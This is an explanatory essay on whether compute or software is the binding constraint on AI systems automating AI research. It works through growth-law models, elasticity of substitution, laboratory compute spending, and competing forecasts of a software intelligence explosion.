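# Is software or compute the binding constraint on AI automating AI research?

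## What AI research uses up, and what it means for one input to be the limit

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. It is already ordinary practice at the leading laboratories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, which it did not do a year earlier. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, November 2026) describes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that also repair research infrastructure and run experiments. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

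AI research produces better AI, and better AI does better research, so progress could speed itself up. Whether it will depends on the inputs to research. One is research labour, the thinking, coding and judgement supplied by people or AI. Another is compute, or computing power, measured in operations or in chips multiplied by time. AI makes research labour cheap, but new chips still take years of manufacturing and construction. The dispute is therefore mostly about software, which here means everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware: algorithms, training methods, data and the code around a model. If AI systems kept improving the software while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, would progress keep accelerating, or would it stall for lack of compute, data or time?

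The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument for runaway AI progress its classic form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The only input in his argument is intelligence. Researchers began to treat compute as central much later, once they saw how much of AI's progress came from larger training runs. In 2020 a group at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, data and training compute. If capability depends that heavily on compute, a laboratory full of brilliant machines might make little progress without new chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil and Barnett (2025) and Ho (2026), among others, for the current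 form of this objection.

### One idea on its way through a laboratory

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same training text if the harder documents came last. So far the idea has used a little research labour and almost nothing else. That labour includes guessing which ideas are worth running on the laboratory's chips, because a laboratory has more ideas than it can test. AI has begun to help with this guessing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

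Next, someone has to write the code, which involves sorting the documents by difficulty, changing the training program and finding the bugs. Labour is still nearly all of the cost, and coding agents have made large gains in this kind of work.

The researcher then compares two small models, one trained on shuffled text and one on sorted text. Each run might take hours on a handful of chips. A trick that helps a small model can help less, or even hurt, in a large one, so the researcher repeats the comparison at several sizes to check whether the gain holds up. These runs use experiment compute, which is the compute used to test ideas rather than for the final training run. Much of the dispute is about how far a laboratory can trust small runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, the scale of the most capable models. They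 also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the extrapolation.

If the gain survives, the laboratory runs larger tests. Developers often call the last of these "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a mass of text) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. The catalogue covers only successful innovations, so it leaves out the compute used on ideas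 that failed.

Last, the sorted-text trick goes into the final training run, together with many other changes that passed their own tests. This run uses training compute, which is the compute that goes into fully training a model. It also needs a lot of data. Such runs can last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, and extra labour cannot easily shorten them. Staff watch for signs of failure and intervene during the run, partly by rule of thumb. Studying the finished model then gives them new ideas, and the loop begins again.

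### Three uses of the same chips

Inference compute, which is the compute used to run trained models, competes with training and experiments for chips. It is now used both to answer customers and to run the AI systems that work as researchers. An AI system that thinks about a problem for an hour occupies chips that could have been running an experiment.

Research and inference mostly run on the same machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats each laboratory's chips as a single fleet that serves both. By its estimate, OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 384,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. But cloud companies also use chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the laboratories may be unable to move those chips to research.

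It is less clear how freely chips move between uses from day to day. A reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk disputes that research and deployment constantly compete for chips. According to the commenter, each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time. One comment is weak evidence, but even if it is accurate, someone has to set the budgets, and chips assigned to one budget are unavailable to the others.

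AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, includes a guess at how a leading company would divide its compute once AI does the research. It allots 5–10% to running the AI researchers, 35% to their experiments, and 20% to producing synthetic training data (text and exercises that models generate). The experiments would therefore use 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as running the AI researchers.

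### Where the money goes

According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's 2024 compute bill was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. The "training" label is misleading, because Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. That is roughly a tenth of the $5 billion or so that OpenAI spent on all research and development (R&D) compute that year. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. R&D compute spending can also rise while final training runs shrink. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's R&D compute bill was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

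Staff cost less than research chips, at least at the three companies for which Epoch AI has set the two side by side.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

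The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's projections from December 2025. It groups staff with everything else, so the true gap between spending on chips and spending on staff is wider than the column shows. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, so their numbers are more reliable.

A table like this doesn't show that compute is the limit. A company that can buy both inputs will keep buying each until the last dollar spent on chips brings the same benefit as the last dollar spent on staff, and the resulting split depends on today's wages. To find the limit, we would need to know what happens when research labour becomes a hundred times cheaper, and no company's accounts cover that yet.

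The stock of compute has also grown. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at roughly $50 billion. This growth makes the historical record hard to interpret, because the dispute is about a frontier laboratory improving its software for years on a fixed set of chips, and nobody has observed that.

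Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its compute. Its September 17, 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes tracking compute allocation, the share of research that AI performs, and the oversight of AI agents. One reason Anthropic gives for tracking compute, quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20 and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

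The 12% figure is secondhand and comes from a single week, and EconoTimes does not explain whether it covers only the chips that run the agents or also those used by the experiments the agents launch. If it covers both, work under closer human direction still used nearly nine tenths of the research chips in July.

### What a binding constraint is

An input is the binding constraint when it is so scarce that adding more of the other inputs does little to speed up research. Suppose a laboratory's researchers can prepare and interpret 20 experiments a month, and its chips can run 40. The laboratory completes only 20 because research labour is the binding constraint. If it doubled its chips, it would still complete 20, and three quarters of the chips would sit idle.

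If the laboratory has only its original chips and AI help doubles its research labour, it completes 40 experiments a month, twice as many as before. If the labour doubles again, it still completes 40, because the chips are already fully used. Someone who measured only the first doubling would find that research speeds up in proportion to labour, and would badly overestimate the effect of the second. The second doubling may even reduce output, because AI workers need chips too. If the added AI workers take a quarter of the chips, the laboratory drops to 30 experiments a month.

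Real research is less rigid than this, because experiments are only a means to discoveries. If one experiment in ten leads to a usable improvement, and better judgement about what to test raises that to one in five, discoveries double on the same chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, and much of the dispute is about its value for thought and compute. A full queue of experiments, of the kind the ChinaTalk commenter describes, is weaker evidence than it seems that compute is the limit, because the next experiment in the queue may not be worth much.

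The binding constraint can change as AI improves. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a job gets faster, the parts that stayed slow come to take up most of the time. But in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their successors without people, only compute limits the pace. The two claims are compatible because the first describes the present and the second describes a laboratory with no human reviewers. People in this debate often disagree without noticing that they are describing different stages. A researcher who says "we are short of good engineers" and an economist who says "compute will be the bottleneck" may both be right.

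### The two positions

The case that cheap coding and thinking are enough starts with the size of the AI workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, the compute that a single leading developer already has could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Each improvement in software makes this workforce larger or more capable, and the laboratory can use the improved systems almost at once, without waiting for new chips. New ideas do get harder to find, but if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, progress keeps accelerating. Researchers express this balance as a number, r, which must exceed 1 for that to happen. The result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion, a large, self-reinforcing acceleration that comes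 from better software on a roughly fixed stock of compute. A workforce of that size and skill would also design better experiments, learn more from small ones, and find ways to run them with less compute.

On the opposing view, an idea in machine learning is a guess until someone tests it, and the tests that count are those near full scale. If millions of researchers replaced thousands on the same chips, each would have about a thousandth as much compute for experiments, and most would be waiting to run them. The supply of new human text also runs short, and a three-month training run still takes three months regardless of the number of researchers.

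Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation might go, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, sets out the assumptions they differed on. One of the most important concerns how much compute experiments need. Chan, Winter and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, but they grant that, on the limited data available, it could not happen through software alone if useful experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They say it is unknown whether this is true.

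## Models of AI improving AI when compute is left out

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion starts by assuming, roughly, that research needs only thought. Under this assumption, experiments require no resources, data never runs out, and a better model starts work as soon as someone has the idea for it. This is unrealistic, but the argument uses it because it leaves only the question of whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

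Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time, because the number of papers needed triples.

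If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (two, then three, then four and a half), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

### The growth law

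Economists have a standard equation for this contest:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research labour, measured in equivalent researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling them less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

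The economist Charles Jones introduced a law of this form in 1995 to describe technology in whole economies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that with a fixed number of researchers, the law does not allow even steady exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population.

Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read:

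growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

In this model, doubling research labour multiplies the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ. Doubling the quality of the software divides that rate by 2^β, because further improvements are harder to make. With a fixed human staff, labour stays constant while improvements keep getting harder, so growth slows.

Full automation links the top to the bottom. Let A stand for inference efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to run an AI researcher of a given ability. If better software halves the compute that each one needs, the same chips run twice as many. Research labour is therefore proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where the constant k depends on the number of chips. Putting kA in place of E gives:

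growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and every improvement in software raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a constant exponential rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it crosses 1 at the same point.)

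### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan, Winter and colleagues put numbers into this equation. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of past AI research. This makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency.

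For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine, and the nine doublings together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r. If β stays at 1.01 but λ is only 0.70, r is about 0.69 and each doubling takes about 24% longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Length in months, r = 1.39 | Months since the start, r = 1.39 | Length in months, r = 0.69 | Months since the start, r = 0.69 |
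|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 49.4 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 25.2 | 111.2 |

After 17 months, software is about 500 times better in the fast case and eight times better in the slow case, where the pace of improvement has also fallen by about half. The slow case takes more than nine years to reach the same 500-fold improvement. The estimates behind the calculation are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1.

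The λ of 1.40 looks suspicious. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, but in the law as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate effort. If λ were 1 and r still 1.39, β would be 0.72, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

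In another respect, the calculation is cautious because it starts at today's pace of progress, as though the AI workforce were initially no more productive than the people it replaces. If millions of AI researchers replaced thousands of people, progress would probably jump immediately.

The equation also cannot hold for long. In the fast case, the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into the two months after the ninth, so software quality would become infinite, a mathematical singularity, after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one, and treats it as a sign that something outside the model must become important earlier. The equation could still be a good guide over a wide range of capabilities before then.

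### Why r might be above 1

Eth and Davidson's case for a software-driven intelligence explosion also begins with an AI workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers. The workforce might be smaller at first, because the earliest AI systems able to do all of AI research might need a lot of compute to run. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this limit to be brief, because the compute needed to run AI systems falls quickly. Their rough guess is that the doubling time of software efficiency would drop from about six months to a month or two.

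Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r. Eth and Davidson start from the historical record, in which AI software has usually improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the central estimate of r is 1.4. They argue that this record undercounts progress because it mostly measures training efficiency. It omits the improvements developers make to models after training, which multiply the gains from training. It also omits new abilities, which have done more to make AI useful than achieving old ones with less compute. Eth and Davidson think each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

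Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the record comes from years when compute was growing fast. With the hardware fixed, researchers would run fewer large experiments and lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of training. The starting point comes from data, but the increases and the reduction are judgements, and they roughly cancel out. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", which is about the strongest conclusion that a range with values above and below 1 can support.

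Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when full automation arrives, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year, roughly as much as today's AI improves in a year from software and hardware together.

The opposite possibility is that r starts above 1 but doesn't stay there. At the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, further research achieves nothing, so r must eventually fall to zero. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden account for this by lowering r by a fixed amount with every doubling. They guess that the limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first systems that fully automate AI research.

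This assumption changes the 17-month result a lot. If r starts at 1.39 and declines in this way over 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of their range, it drops below 1 after about ten doublings. The pace peaks at about five times its starting level after about 20 months and never reaches ten times. Davidson and Houlden still forecast fast progress, because they expect software progress to speed up immediately when AI takes over, with a median estimate of eightfold. After allowing for scarce compute, they put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They give about 60% odds that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% odds that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

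### What should count as better software

E = kA follows from simple arithmetic if A is inference efficiency. But the available estimates of r measure training efficiency, the compute needed to train a model to a given level. When training efficiency doubles, a laboratory can use the same chips to train a model that would previously have taken twice the compute. That model is a better researcher, but it is not obvious how many ordinary researchers it equals. Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that the equivalent number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

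With their values of λ and β, a doubling of training efficiency has to add at least 65% to the effective workforce for progress to accelerate. They assume it adds 100%. If better training produced only slightly better researchers, progress would slow down instead, even with the same λ and β.

The proportional rule could instead undervalue gains in ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord makes a related argument about models that count only efficiency. He writes that they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence.

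Modelling intelligence directly is harder, because nobody knows what scale to use. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both scales are valid, so whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on which one is used.

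Efficiency can be measured, but increasing it may not improve every ability. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, current methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks without such a check. If parts of AI research, such as deciding which problem is worth a year of work, can't be checked this way, A could rise a long way without AI getting better at them.

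### Whether a million researchers can work at once

The growth law uses the same λ at every scale, so doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a thousand researchers to start with or a billion. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this comes from fields growing by a few percent a year. In their 17-month calculation, however, the workforce grows about 500-fold.

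Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the assumption cannot hold without limit. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of these steps must wait for others. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at the same time, but someone has to develop those tools first.

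Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers ways of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Systems that let many AI agents work as a team are an early example. The scarcer of the two, research labour or the technology for using it all at once, then limits the effective amount of research.

If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a sustained acceleration.

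Two features of AI research make this a real concern. Experiments and training runs contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, no matter how many chips are available. Large groups also have to avoid repeating work and learn from each other's results. AI systems should be better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time gain. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer directions than a thousand people would.

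The objection weakens the evidence for an explosion more than the evidence against one. A historical r below 1 would still rule out a software explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one, because the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Such a test would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder.

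### The time between rounds of improvement

The growth law is also continuous, meaning it assumes that each improvement contributes to further research as soon as it exists. In practice AI improves in rounds, because a laboratory has to develop, train and deploy a better model before that model can help with research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it matters far more than the standard equation suggests.

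If every round takes the same time, software quality cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains per round, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires the rounds to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would fit into four years, but rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their sum grows without limit. If the rounds shrink quickly enough, even a fixed gain in each one is enough to produce a singularity.

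Growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than exponential. If the laboratory in the 17-month calculation upgrades its AI researchers only once every three months, with the same λ and β, software improves by about 40% in the first round and nearly doubles in the sixth. After 18 months it is about 18 times better than at the start, a level the continuous version reaches after 13 months. A 500-fold improvement takes a little over two years instead of 17 months, without the sudden rush at the end of the continuous version.

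Rounds of improvement vary greatly in length today. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, while a better method of pre-training takes months to yield gains. Ord thinks very short rounds would soon run out of gains if nothing else changed, because they affect only a small part of the system. He considers it highly unlikely that the length of a round can approach zero.

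If each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, growth would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as automation shortens the rounds, become exponential again at a much faster rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally plateau.

Rising growth rates imply a future singularity in the standard model, but not in Ord's more general framework. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the growth rate could keep rising by ten points a month forever without capability becoming infinite on any date. An estimate of r above 1 over a limited range is evidence that an explosion is possible, but it can't confirm one. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times.

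Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July, reports that Ord thinks AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Ord doesn't find this very reassuring, because a constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress every year.

### Help from hardware, and tasks that resist automation

Better AI can design better chips as well as better software, and the money it earns can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In the model, growth explodes if the combined strength of these links and of reinvested income exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

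So software research could have an r below 1 and still contribute to an explosion. In the slow case above, with λ = 0.70 and β = 1.01, software progress slows down on its own. But if every doubling of software quality also led, through better and cheaper chips, to about 45% of a doubling in the compute that runs AI researchers, the workforce would grow just fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

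An earlier overview from Forethought estimated the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower. They make some kind of explosion more likely, but they do not help a laboratory limited to the chips it already owns.

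The same work also covers tasks that AI cannot yet do. By Amdahl's law, research could never go more than ten times faster if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed. Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion could still happen before automation is complete, as long as the automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Whether it will is an empirical question, and Chan, Winter and colleagues observe that there are no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

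### When acceleration sustains itself

E = kA applies only after full automation. Today people and AI systems do research together, staff and compute both keep growing, and progress could speed up for any of these reasons. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors look for a test that works at this earlier stage. They ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI capabilities accelerating even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who quote the definition, regard this as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. They say productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the required level, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

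By this standard, a laboratory whose models improve faster every year may still be far from an explosion. If it also doubles its chips every year, the acceleration might stop as soon as its chip supply stops growing. A laboratory could also meet the standard and accelerate only slightly, so meeting it doesn't imply that years of progress will happen in months.

Cunningham and his co-authors break the feedback into separate links, estimate the strength of each, and combine the estimates. In a 2026 research note for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier AI, two of these researchers say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. In the growth law, the assumption E = kA and the exponent λ together represent that link. The two describe the paper's estimates of the links as a loose first draft and ask laboratories to release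 more data.

The two economists do not think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration. They list several ways it could fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. All of these shortages except data involve compute, yet the growth law has no separate term for compute.

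## Models in which research needs compute as well as thought

To add compute to the growth law, economists replace research labour, E, with research effort, Y, which depends on both labour and experiments. They usually combine the two with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour, both scaled so that today's amounts equal 1. The weight a is the share of its research budget that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend on compute today. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is 0.7 and labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to compute, the laboratory will use about 7% more labour per unit of compute.

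Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other, so a laboratory whose chips can run 40 experiments a month can't run more by adding researchers. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, the formula becomes K^a · L^(1−a).

Suppose compute stays at 1, a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, so σ is about 0.71. If labour grows tenfold, L^ρ falls to about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and 0.70^(−2.5) is about 2.4, so ten times the labour yields 2.4 times the research effort. As labour grows further, L^ρ approaches zero but stays positive, so the average stays above 0.5 and effort stays below 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

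| σ | ρ | Effort with labour ×10 | Effort with labour ×100 | Effort with labour ×1,000 | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | ×1.8 | ×2.0 | ×2.0 | ×2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | ×2.4 | ×3.9 | ×4.9 | ×5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | ×2.8 | ×6.0 | ×10 | ×32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | ×3.0 | ×7.7 | ×18 | ×1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | ×3.2 | ×10 | ×32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | ×4.3 | ×30 | ×266 | no ceiling |

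A σ of 0.71 and a σ of 1 give similar results with ten times the labour (2.4 and 3.2), but the results differ by a factor of more than six with a thousand times the labour. A laboratory that has increased its labour only a few-fold will therefore struggle to tell from its own experience whether a ceiling exists.

The ceiling also depends on a. By one estimate, compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If a is set to that share, the ceiling at σ = 0.71 drops from 5.7 to 2.8.

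With effort in place of labour, the growth law becomes:

growth rate of A = Y^λ / A^β

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this leads to an explosion if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the labour-only model. If σ is exactly 1, the labour exponent shrinks from λ to (1−a)·λ, which then has to exceed β. With a = 0.5 and the earlier values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, that is 0.70 against 1.01, so progress slows down just as in the earlier slow case. The absence of a ceiling isn't enough for an explosion. (Halving λ may be too harsh, because the 1.40 comes from data that count only researchers as an input, over years when compute was growing too.)

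If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed human staff would then produce an explosion without AI. But these conditions describe the long run. At σ = 0.83, a laboratory could still do ten times as much research before nearing the ceiling.

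### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models with labour as the only input overstate the case for an explosion if better software doesn't make experiments much cheaper. It also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because new hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

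Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the fuller argument. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses the rest of the economy as a guide. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI considers this low enough for a software-only acceleration to fizzle out before software becomes ten times more efficient.

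The growth law gives one way to arrive at that figure. If research labour became unlimited overnight and σ were 0.71, research effort would jump 5.7-fold and stay there, while each improvement made the next one harder to find. If r is 1, progress would be back to its old pace by the time software was 5.7 times better, and it would keep slowing after that. If r is 1.39, progress wouldn't fall back to its old pace until software was 11 times better. So the claim roughly holds, provided that σ is about 0.7 and experiments don't come to need less compute.

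Among the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in software, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter for progress, but it doesn't show whether labour could replace them. Epoch AI also notes that programmers have spent decades automating their own work, first with software libraries and more recently with AI tools, without dramatically speeding up science. That observation dates from early 2025, before AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, and it concerns how research tasks depend on one another, not how they depend on compute.

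Epoch AI concludes that a software-only explosion is unlikely by default, though it acknowledges that the evidence is poor and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

### Forethought's replies

Tom Davidson replied a few weeks later in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He treats estimates of σ from the wider economy, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87, as weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

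The estimates also mostly cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it has reorganised, so σ tends to look higher over longer periods. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. As an extreme example of substitution, he mentions that unlimited AI researchers could simulate experiments by doing the arithmetic in their heads. He does not think this is practical, and it wouldn't help a laboratory with fixed chips, because an AI system would use far more compute to reason through the arithmetic than a chip needs to do it directly.

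Davidson's point about intelligence is stronger. Manufacturing data show what happens when a firm has more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. A smarter researcher chooses better experiments, learns more from each one, and stops failing ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are not much data, but at σ = 0.71 even an unlimited number of ordinary researchers would speed up progress by slightly less than six times.

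Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. A σ of 0.71 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make AI software improve even six times faster than today. He considers any ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, and doubts one below 30 times. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, and grants that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

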